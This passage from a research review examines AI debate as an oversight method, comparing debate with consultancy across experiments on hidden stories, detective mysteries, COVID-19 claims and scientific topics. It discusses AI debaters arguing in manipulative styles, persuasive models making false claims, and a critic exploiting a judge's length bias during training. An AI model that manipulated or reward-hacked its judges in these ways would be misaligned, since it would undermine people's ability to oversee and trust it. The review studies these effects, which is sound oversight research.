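The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative, because these judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Debate gave these judges little or no help. Much of debate's benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from giving judges information they lacked rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

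The reasons for wrong verdicts also differed. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed logic-puzzle debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, often after the debater with the right answer had identified the flaw in the opponent's case. The relevant argument was in the transcript, so better selection of arguments would not have helped much. In AI debates about a hidden story, by contrast, poor selection contributed to two thirds of the errors.

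Kenton and colleagues also tested consultancy in which the AI adviser defends the answer it chose. On questions with a hidden text, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge could do well by always agreeing with it. Judges in this kind of consultancy were more accurate overall than judges in a comparable debate. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in debate. Which format is better depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm comes from missing its errors.

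The finding that debate beats consultancy has held up best over these years. After Michael et al. reported it, Khan et al., Arnesen et al. and Kenton et al. all found it with different debaters and judges. In 2026 Elasky et al. again concluded that debate helps weak judges. Michael et al. found no advantage with AI debaters, but within a year Khan et al. found one with a newer model and better selection of arguments.

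The claim that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate has found less support. Kenton and colleagues saw a modest improvement with stronger debaters when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and no clear trend otherwise. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters somewhat more persuasive but did not noticeably improve judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues had instead generated up to 32 arguments and mostly used the judge's own model to choose among them. Kenton and colleagues had no human judges, so later experiments would have to test whether people benefit from debate without an information gap.

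### Too few debates on each question

All these results are averages over many questions. Judges with the same average can differ in how much their verdicts depend on the selection of quotations, as the two imaginary judges who both scored 67% did. A second debate on each question would help measure this dependence. Suppose judges are right in 84% of debates. The two verdicts on a question would always agree if the question alone determined them, but they would disagree on about 27% of questions (2 × 0.84 × 0.16) if every question had an 84% chance of a right verdict that depended entirely on the quotations.

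Michael and colleagues held more than one debate on some questions. These repeat debates showed no sign that the question determined the verdict, but fewer than 50 questions can have been debated more than once.

Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight human verdicts on each of their 47 questions in each format. When they combined the verdicts on a question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. When one verdict was wrong, the others on the same question were usually right, so most errors were not caused by the question itself. However, the software generated a new debate for every judge, so, as the researchers acknowledge, combining verdicts may have cancelled out the judges' mistakes, the debaters' mistakes or both.

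There is weak evidence that debates on the same question vary a lot in quality. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debates several times and the majority decided, about a fifth of its errors disappeared. Combining human verdicts from different debates removed well over half of the human judges' errors. Variation in debate quality could explain the difference, but so could different people making different mistakes while repeated runs of one model make the same ones.

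Kenton and colleagues generated two debates on many of their questions, with the answers' positions swapped, but averaged the two verdicts before calculating their margins of error. The average doesn't show how often the verdicts disagreed. Similarly, their finding that choosing the best of four arguments made little difference to accuracy doesn't show how many verdicts changed. If accuracy is 80% both with and without that choice, up to 40% of the verdicts could have changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

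The order of the arguments is the only part of the selection that Khan and colleagues tested with everything else fixed. They showed AI judges the same arguments twice, swapping the positions of the two answers and their debaters. Some verdicts reversed, most often with GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. Human judges showed little preference for either position, which fits the weak order effects that psychologists find when people read everything before deciding.

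The same materials could have been used for a similar test of whether the verdict depends on which evidence the judge sees. Best-of-16 sampling produces 15 unused arguments for every one in the transcript. Researchers could use these to build several debates on the same question, show each debate to several judges, and count how often the verdict changes. Each version would need a different group of human judges, because people would remember the story from the first debate, but an AI judge could read all of them.

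## Debates about detective stories

In the debates about hidden stories, judges often went wrong because the decisive passage never came up. Liu and colleagues tested whether the way a debater argues can also sway judges when the facts stay the same. They rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style and measured how far verdicts moved towards that side. In their data, accuracy also differed greatly between debates that the true side opened and debates that the false side opened, but this difference is hard to interpret.

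### Four mysteries with known culprits

The debates are about four short detective stories. In one, a wealthy hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a dinner party, and a guest named Fiona steals it. Her pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. One AI debater accused Fiona, and the other accused a noisy colonel with large coat pockets. The researchers used readers' votes on a mystery website to choose the second suspect in each story. They picked the innocent character with the highest number of "guilty" votes minus "innocent" votes.

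Both debaters could use the whole story, but the judge saw only the debate. Each debater first gave an account of the events, presenting facts that suited its side without accusing anyone, and then made an accusation and a rebuttal. A plan written in advance fixed which facts each speech would contain, so these debaters had much less freedom to select evidence than those in the earlier experiments.

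Each story had 17 debates, one unmanipulated and 16 manipulated. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. They had to open the speeches in order but could return to earlier ones, and they gave one verdict at the end. A correct verdict earned an extra $0.50.

Overall, about 52% of the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment picked the real culprit, barely better than guessing between two suspects. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' debates were right 84% of the time, though those debates used different stories and the debaters chose their own quotations. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group that judged without a debate or with a single adviser, so we can't tell from their experiment whether debate helped.

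### When one side argues manipulatively

The researchers used four manipulative styles. A debater might keep returning to one early fact as the standard for judging everything else, rely on faulty reasoning, describe ordinary points in technical language, or argue at greater length. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason with its own supporting facts, so the judge saw a different selection of evidence as well as more words.

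On average, manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for each style ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant, and the experiment found no evidence that the styles differed in strength. With only about 75 judges for each style, it could easily have missed real effects of individual styles and differences between styles.

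Story difficulty can't explain the overall shift, because the researchers manipulated each side equally often in every story. But the average hides a difference between the two speakers:

| Side that argued manipulatively | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|
| Neither | 71% |
| First speaker | 67% |
| Second speaker | 50% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the unmanipulated debates, manipulation did not help the first speaker but gained the second speaker 21 points. Perhaps it mainly helps the side that would otherwise lose. The top row could also be too high by chance, since it comes from only 72 judges and four debates.

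Liu and colleagues' screening of manipulated debates probably made the effect on people larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The AI judges shifted by about 25 points, compared with 8.6 for people on the same measure, but the screening guaranteed that the AI judges would shift somewhat. Still, a debater trained to win would also learn which speeches work on its judge, and Khan and colleagues' debaters similarly chose the best of 16 arguments.

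The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote the manipulative side's accusation and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches unchanged. If the first speaker switched to technical language, the second speaker still rebutted the plain version and couldn't point out that the new terms added nothing. The case for debate depends on such replies, so this experiment is a better test of how easily judges are swayed than of how well an opponent can protect them.

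### Judges who noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any biased arguing. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate correctly named the side responsible, and 11% correctly named the style.

Judges who correctly named the side favored by the manipulation were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the other judges). Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they named the side after giving their verdict, and people who have just ruled against a side may be more willing to call it biased.

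Noticing the manipulation did not make judges more accurate. Those who named the manipulative side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is unsurprising, because the researchers gave the manipulative style to the true side as often as to the false one, so the style was no clue to which side was true. Spotting manipulation would be more useful where debaters defending wrong answers rely on it more than their opponents do.

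Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy either. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Judges who were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were not, although the difference was only just significant.

One result looks more promising. Among the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed, 77% of those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of the rest. Most of this difference came from the necklace story, in which 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Some of those 16 had focused on the large pockets of the colonel's coat, although the hostess had hung it up when he arrived.

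These figures don't show that judges would do better if told to look for physical evidence. The heel marks point to Fiona, so a judge who had chosen her for any reason would probably mention them afterwards. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

### Did speaking first help?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. At face value, these results suggest that speaking order matters more than any of the manipulative styles.

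Liu and colleagues write that they balanced the speaking order, and across the four stories they did. Within each story, however, the same side always spoke first. The true side opened every debate about the quarterback and the necklace, and the false side opened every debate about a stolen trophy and a missing briefcase. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories as well as between two speaking orders:

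difference in accuracy = effect of speaking first + difference in difficulty

The left side of the equation is about 22 points. If the two pairs of debates were equally difficult, speaking first was worth all 22. If the quarterback and necklace debates were 10 points easier for some other reason, speaking first was worth 12, and if they were 10 points harder, it was worth 32. The verdicts alone can't separate the effect of speaking first from the difference in difficulty.

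The table below gives three sets of figures from the appendices. The human judges' accuracy covers only the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed. The readers' column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes that went to either of the two suspects on the mystery website, where people read the whole story. The last column shows how the six AI judges ruled on the unmanipulated debate.

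| Story | Side that spoke first | Human judges who were right | Readers' guilty votes for the culprit | AI judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | True | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| Necklace | True | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Trophy | False | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| Briefcase | False | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the trophy and briefcase debates even though both had the same speaking order, so something other than order can produce a gap as large as the one in question. The briefcase story was especially difficult. Its detective identifies the thief among four train porters from small signs of character, such as a well-pressed uniform, and one judge admitted to choosing by gut feeling.

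Four stories are also too few to rule out chance. There are six ways to choose the two in which the true side speaks first. If order made no difference and the researchers had chosen at random, the true side would have had a one in six chance of speaking first in the two stories on which judges did best. The researchers report a probability below 0.001, but their calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent, even though many judges read the same debate and each read about one of only four stories.

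The other two columns provide some support for a real order effect. Among people who read the full stories, the culprit's share of the votes averaged 68% for the pair that the true side opened and 72% for the other pair. By this measure, the pair on which the human judges did worse was not inherently harder. But a clear story can still lead to a confusing debate if the plan includes poor evidence for the true side.

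The AI judges are a better check on that possibility because they read the same debates as the human judges. On the unmanipulated debates, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. Across all 68 debates, their accuracy was 43% and 63% respectively, almost the reverse of the human figures. If the trophy and briefcase debates were simply worse for the true side, the AI judges should have struggled with them too. But the AI judges may have had their own bias towards the last speaker, which would have hidden the difficulty.

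A 22-point effect is surprising given earlier results. These judges read everything before giving a single verdict and could look back at earlier speeches. The trial experiments tended to find weaker order effects when people judged all the evidence together, and Khan and colleagues' human judges showed little preference for either position. But the first speaker here gave the judge the first account of the whole case, which could shape how the judge understood everything that followed.

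Speaking first probably helped somewhat in these debates, but we can't say by how much. The obvious next experiment is to rerun the same four cases with the other side opening.

### AI judges and the last word

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the opposite advantage with an AI judge. Four language models debated 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, in every possible pairing. Each debater spoke three times, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings.

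The second speaker can answer everything the first has said, and it speaks last. As in the older experiments on trial evidence, some of its advantage may come from this extra chance to rebut rather than from the position itself. The questions had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether the judge became less accurate.

How the debaters got their positions could also explain part of the result. The first speaker chose a position, and the second had to defend the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own views. In response, models often chose the position that such a judge would like. But the real judge had no such personality and had been told to be objective.

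One question, for example, is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. A model that expects a warlike judge might argue for continuing, leaving its opponent the position most judges would consider easier to defend. The researchers repeated each debate with the other model opening, but if both models chose the harder position when they opened, the first speaker defended it both times.

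In the debates where speakers took turns, this judge favoured the same answer to a given question about 86% of the time on average, whichever models were debating. If the second speaker defended that answer more often than the first, it would have won more often even if speaking order had no effect. Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had previously said they believed, which would also have hurt first speakers who had switched sides.

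### Debates decided by a vote

Some AI debates have no judge. Several models discuss a question and can change their answers, and the majority decides. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied speaking order in groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and other subjects, speaking in turn for four rounds.

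The researchers asked the same questions twice, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last, so differences between questions can't explain the result, though they might in the detective debates. They measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when working alone and the group settled on one of their two answers. The group adopted the strong model's answer 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% of the time when it spoke last.

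This large change in influence had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. The strong model wasn't always right, and the groups often agreed from the start.

The first speaker's advantage seems to come from the models' willingness to agree. In the first round, only the first speaker answers without seeing anyone else's reasoning. When Xu and colleagues instructed the strong model to be less agreeable, its influence when speaking last rose from 59% to 68%. Debaters with assigned sides can't give in like this, so the result doesn't imply that a judge would also favour the first speaker.

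An early speaker can also change what the others write, while rearranging finished arguments changes only what the reader sees first. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues rearranged answers that models had written independently, and the later answers had more influence. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) reports a similar test with two models that reread each other's previous answers before replying. Swapping the order of those answers made little difference when the models had similar randomness settings, but it could make a significant difference when their settings were far apart.

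An early advantage may also fade in a longer debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had AI models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tried all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, all three expressed more right-leaning views when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning views when the Democrat did. After ten rounds, their closing statements tended to be much the same regardless of who had spoken first.

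The experiment measured the speakers' own attitudes, not a judge's verdict, but it suggests that a debate's length could affect how much the opening matters. The detective debates ended after three speeches a side, which may have left the second speaker too little time to undo the first speaker's account of the case.

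## Judges who already hold a belief

Most judges in the experiments so far knew nothing about the story or the case before the debate began, but people who judge real questions often have an opinion already. If they rule according to that opinion whatever the debaters say, the selection of arguments hardly matters. Several recent experiments recorded what people believed before they heard any arguments, so we can compare the influence of prior beliefs with that of the selection of arguments.

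### Rating an argument by its conclusion

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026), Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked people how true they considered eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate the quality of an argument about each claim. A good argument might compare the US gun homicide rate with the average for similar countries, while a bad one might restate the claim or appeal to tradition. They report that people could tell good arguments from bad ones, but agreeing with an argument could raise its rating more than good evidence did. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, puts the effect of agreement in the first experiment at roughly three times the effect of quality.

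The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves, in which some of the evidence supported the claim and the rest opposed it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used nearly the same sentences in a different order and ended with different conclusions. Participants still gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning.

The factor of three depends on the materials and the participants. Quality would have had a larger effect if the bad arguments had been worse, and agreement would probably have had a smaller effect if the participants had held milder opinions. Rating an argument also differs from giving a verdict, because someone can dislike an argument and still change their mind. The participants read no replies to the arguments, and many of the claims had no correct answer. To measure the effect on verdicts, researchers have to ask judges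 the same question before and after a debate.

### COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy using 68 human judges, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of them. The judges read a factual claim, said whether they thought it was true and how confident they were, and then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with scientific sources to cite. In both formats, judges could ask questions before answering again. There were 448 sessions of each format.

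| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance.

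The two groups of judges started at nearly the same accuracy, so their general views had little to do with how many claims they got right. Many of the claims were too specific. Someone who believes in masks, for example, may not know how much better surgical masks are than homemade ones at blocking aerosols. The first answer to the claim itself is a better measure of what a judge believed beforehand, and the published figures are detailed enough to follow what happened to it:

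| What judges did | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right first answer | 15% | 31% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer | 45% | 46% |

Debate corrected no more errors than consultancy did. Its advantage was that it talked fewer people out of answers that were already right.

In the consultancy sessions, the adviser was randomly assigned a side, so the influence of the judge's first answer can also be compared directly with that of the arguments. Judges kept their first answer 86% of the time when the adviser supported it, but only 40% of the time when the adviser opposed it. Hearing one side instead of the other therefore made a difference of 46 percentage points.

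The judges' first answers made a smaller difference, of 26 points. Judges who had agreed with the adviser from the start sided with it 86% of the time, and those who had disagreed did so 60% of the time. This shows that people with an opinion on a controversial subject can still be strongly influenced by what they happen to hear, though leaving out one side altogether is an extreme form of selection that never occurs in a debate.

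Sceptics changed their answer 52% of the time when the adviser opposed them, compared with 66% for judges with mainstream views. This may be why consultancy hurt the mainstream judges' accuracy. They were right more often than not to begin with, so an adviser who opposed them was usually wrong.

### Ten scientific topics

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and a larger team ran five versions of an experiment, with 507 participants in total. The team chose ten scientific and technological topics on which few people have strong views, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. For supersonic aircraft,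 one specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The other was that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

In the debate on this question, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't work yet. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither knew what the judge believed. They wrote their statements at the same time, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

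The researchers wrote each false specific statement so that it fitted the false general one. Before the debates, about two thirds of participants' specific answers matched their general belief. The table separates the judges by that general belief:

| General belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
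| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate significantly improved judges' accuracy overall, but consultancy did not. Judges with the wrong general belief gained the most from debate, though they also had the most room to improve, and the gain within that group was not statistically significant. A 600-word debate evidently didn't erase the belief, because these judges were still 26 points less accurate than the others afterwards.

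The two formats are hard to compare because the debate group's accuracy started 10 points lower, partly because 49% of its members had the wrong general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy group. After the sessions, the debate group was 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group. With 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, the 95% interval for that difference is about −6 to 24 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that judges end up more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

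Comparing how much each group improved gives a larger difference, about 19 points, but this comparison favours debate because a group that starts below 50% partly through bad luck will tend to do better when people answer again, even if they learn nothing. But such luck can't easily explain the whole improvement. Of the 23 debate judges who changed their answer, 19 moved to the right answer and 4 moved away from it. If changing had nothing to do with the truth, we would expect about 13 or 14 to move to the right answer, because more debate judges had started out wrong than right. In consultancy, 16 judges moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it.

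The researchers also tested whether a debate changes what people believe about the wider topic. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the question they had answered before the debate. The 95% interval for the 58% figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the debate may not have helped.

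Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debate. People who read only one party's case in the lawsuit experiments were similarly overconfident. After a debate, judges whose confidence was 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Liu and colleagues found no relation between confidence and accuracy in the detective debates, so confidence may indicate accuracy only for some questions.

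### Juries

A single judge may happen to hold a wrong belief, and a jury might compensate for that. Carro and colleagues formed 72 imaginary juries of three from people who had read the same debate and answered separately. By simple majority, the juries were right in 43.1% of cases before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, they were right in 45.8% of cases before and 65.3% after. After the debate, weighted voting got two more of the 72 juries right than simple majority did.

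Discussion did not help further. In a separate condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after each member had read the debate and answered alone. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

Voting also made the general belief of the majority more important, since a vote evens out differences between judges but not a belief that most of them share. With weighted votes, juries were correct 86% of the time after the debate when most members had the right general belief, and 44% of the time when most had the wrong one. The gap was 42 points, compared with 26 points among the 92 people who judged alone.

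### AI judges and the order of the arguments

AI judges gained less from the same debates. They began with an advantage, because their training data had probably included most of the facts. Of the five larger models tested, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, which rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the change was not quite significant. All three small open models did worse after debate, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

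To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. The results differed widely:

| AI judge instructed to hold the wrong belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |

These figures may measure how closely the model followed instructions more than what it believed. It was instructed to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

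Juries of AI models did not solve the problem either. Voting brought no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate than human judges. They instructed GPT-4o to play each of their human participants, with the same background and views on COVID-19. In one version, the debaters knew whom the judge was playing and could choose arguments to suit. This could have helped the debater with the wrong answer exploit the judge's beliefs, but the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had this information and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time.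 The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the results for people cover only COVID-19.

The appendices to the experiment on scientific topics report a direct test of order, in which the researchers presented each debate twice, once with the argument for the right answer first and once with it second. The small open models strongly favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the right argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Both orders used the same questions and arguments, so differences between questions can't explain the result, though they might in the detective debates.

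Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. The direction of the effect can also differ, as in the earlier experiment by Carro and colleagues on questions of opinion, where Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker.

The published results don't compare the two orders for human judges, although 324 people judged one of these debates before any discussion and the data are public. If half of them read each order, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 11 points. It could detect an effect as large as the 22 points in the detective debates, but not a small one.

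### Trusting the AI's own answer

A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI system instead of the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI model was usually but not always right. Each person answered four hard questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

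The final answers of people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on their first answers, and both would have reached 75% by always agreeing with the model.

Reading both arguments made people defer to the model less. On average, their odds of giving the model's answer roughly tripled during the session, while the other group's odds grew about fivefold. When the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation. However, Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with AI judges.

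A benefit like this is easy to miss in an overall average. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 12-point gain on those would raise total accuracy by just 3 points. That gain could still be the most valuable effect of debate, because a judge who always agrees with the AI never catches its errors.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions. They read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also had a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, about as often as the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

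Experts had looked at the lists for questions the model got wrong and judged that each contained at least one point likely to lead to the right answer. Participants either did not follow up the useful point or did not recognize what it implied. Selective exposure could be one reason, since they chose what to look up after reading the model's answer, but the experiment didn't test this. In a debate, the opponent would follow up the useful point for them.

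### How much a first answer explains

In both experiments that recorded verdicts before and after debate, about three quarters of judges kept their first answer (74% for the COVID-19 claims and 75% for the scientific topics). Many of these judges might still have changed their answer if they had been shown different arguments, as 60% of Rahman and colleagues' judges did when they heard only an adviser who opposed them.

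A better measure is how much of the variation in accuracy the first answers account for. This is the same kind of share as the 34% that the choice of article explained in the school merger experiment. The figures below follow from the published counts:

| Experiment | Share explained by the first answer: debate | Share explained by the first answer: consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 18% | 5% |
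| Scientific topics | 29% | 2% |

In the COVID-19 consultancies, the adviser's side explained about 23%. Judges' first answers therefore mattered least when the selection of arguments was most one-sided. They mattered more in debate, probably because the opposing arguments partly cancelled out and left many judges near where they had started. Judges' fixed opinions can make debate verdicts look stable even if the arguments are poor.

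Even in debate, the first answers leave 71% to 82% of the variation unexplained. Some of the variation they do explain isn't due to belief, because an easy question leads to right answers both before and after the debate. The rest includes the effects of the question, the judge, the debate and chance, which neither experiment can separate. The scientific debates came in two orders but with only one set of arguments per question, so nobody knows how the same judges would have answered after reading a different set.

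The choice of arguments can probably affect the outcome most when judges are unsure. In the COVID-19 debates, judges whose first answer was wrong corrected it 62% of the time if their confidence in it was 40 or less, compared with 33% if it was 70 or more. Confidence made no clear difference to how often judges gave up a right answer. Judges of the scientific topics also improved more if they had been unsure, but the difference was only about 4 points and could be due to chance.

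## Debates about code and mathematics, and the effect of more or longer arguments

A judge without a firm opinion can easily notice how much each side has to say. Psychologists have tested whether adding arguments makes a message more persuasive. In 2026, several teams tested how AI debaters use more turns and more room to argue when the judge can see the whole problem.

### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

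In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave people a persuasive message about introducing a graduation exam, with either three or nine arguments that were either strong or weak. Some readers learned that the exam would start the following year, others in ten years. According to the Japanese-language summary *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, readers were influenced by the number of arguments and not their quality when the exam was far off. When it was close, quality mattered instead. Adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive to these more concerned readers, and adding weak ones made it less so.

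Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, connect the result to a rule of thumb by which people assume a long message is strong without examining its arguments. Other experiments give conflicting results about who follows this rule. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments persuaded people more than two only if they expected to discuss the topic later. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant overall effect. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, concluded from four experiments on political and health topics that adding weak arguments can also make a message less persuasive.

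The readers who cared about the exam could tell a weak argument from a strong one. If a conscientious debate judge can too, padding a case with weak points should backfire. But a judge may be just as motivated as those readers and still be unable to tell, and the number of arguments is then one of the few things the judge can assess.

### Factual claims in conversations with AI

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK, and counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight styles of argument they tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions of the experiment.

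The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, it made at least twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive.

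Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cut an AI model's replies from an average of 294 words to about 55 and slowed them to human speed. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model moved people's opinions about 10 points instead of 14. It was then only as persuasive as elite competitive debaters who had practised against it. With two thirds fewer claims, the model still kept more than two thirds of its effect, so the later claims probably added less than the first ones. The slower replies may also have contributed to the drop in persuasion.

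People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied (a correlation of 0.05). But nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and the policy questions had no correct answers. An opponent might have exposed the false claims, though answering nine of them would leave little room for anything else.

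### Training a critic with a word limit

Zachary Kenton, who had led the 2024 comparison of debates with and without a hidden text, later worked with another team on training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition mathematics, where they could check the final answers. RLAIF is training in which an AI model's verdicts provide the reward, and the reward hacking they studied is judge hacking. Each debate went as follows:

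1. A generator, based on a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and criticizes it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight times whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

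The training raised the probability of responses that earned more reward. The researchers never updated the judge and used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained one generator without a critic and another directly on the correct answers.

In early trials, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's bias towards long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. The team then penalized critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits.

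The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

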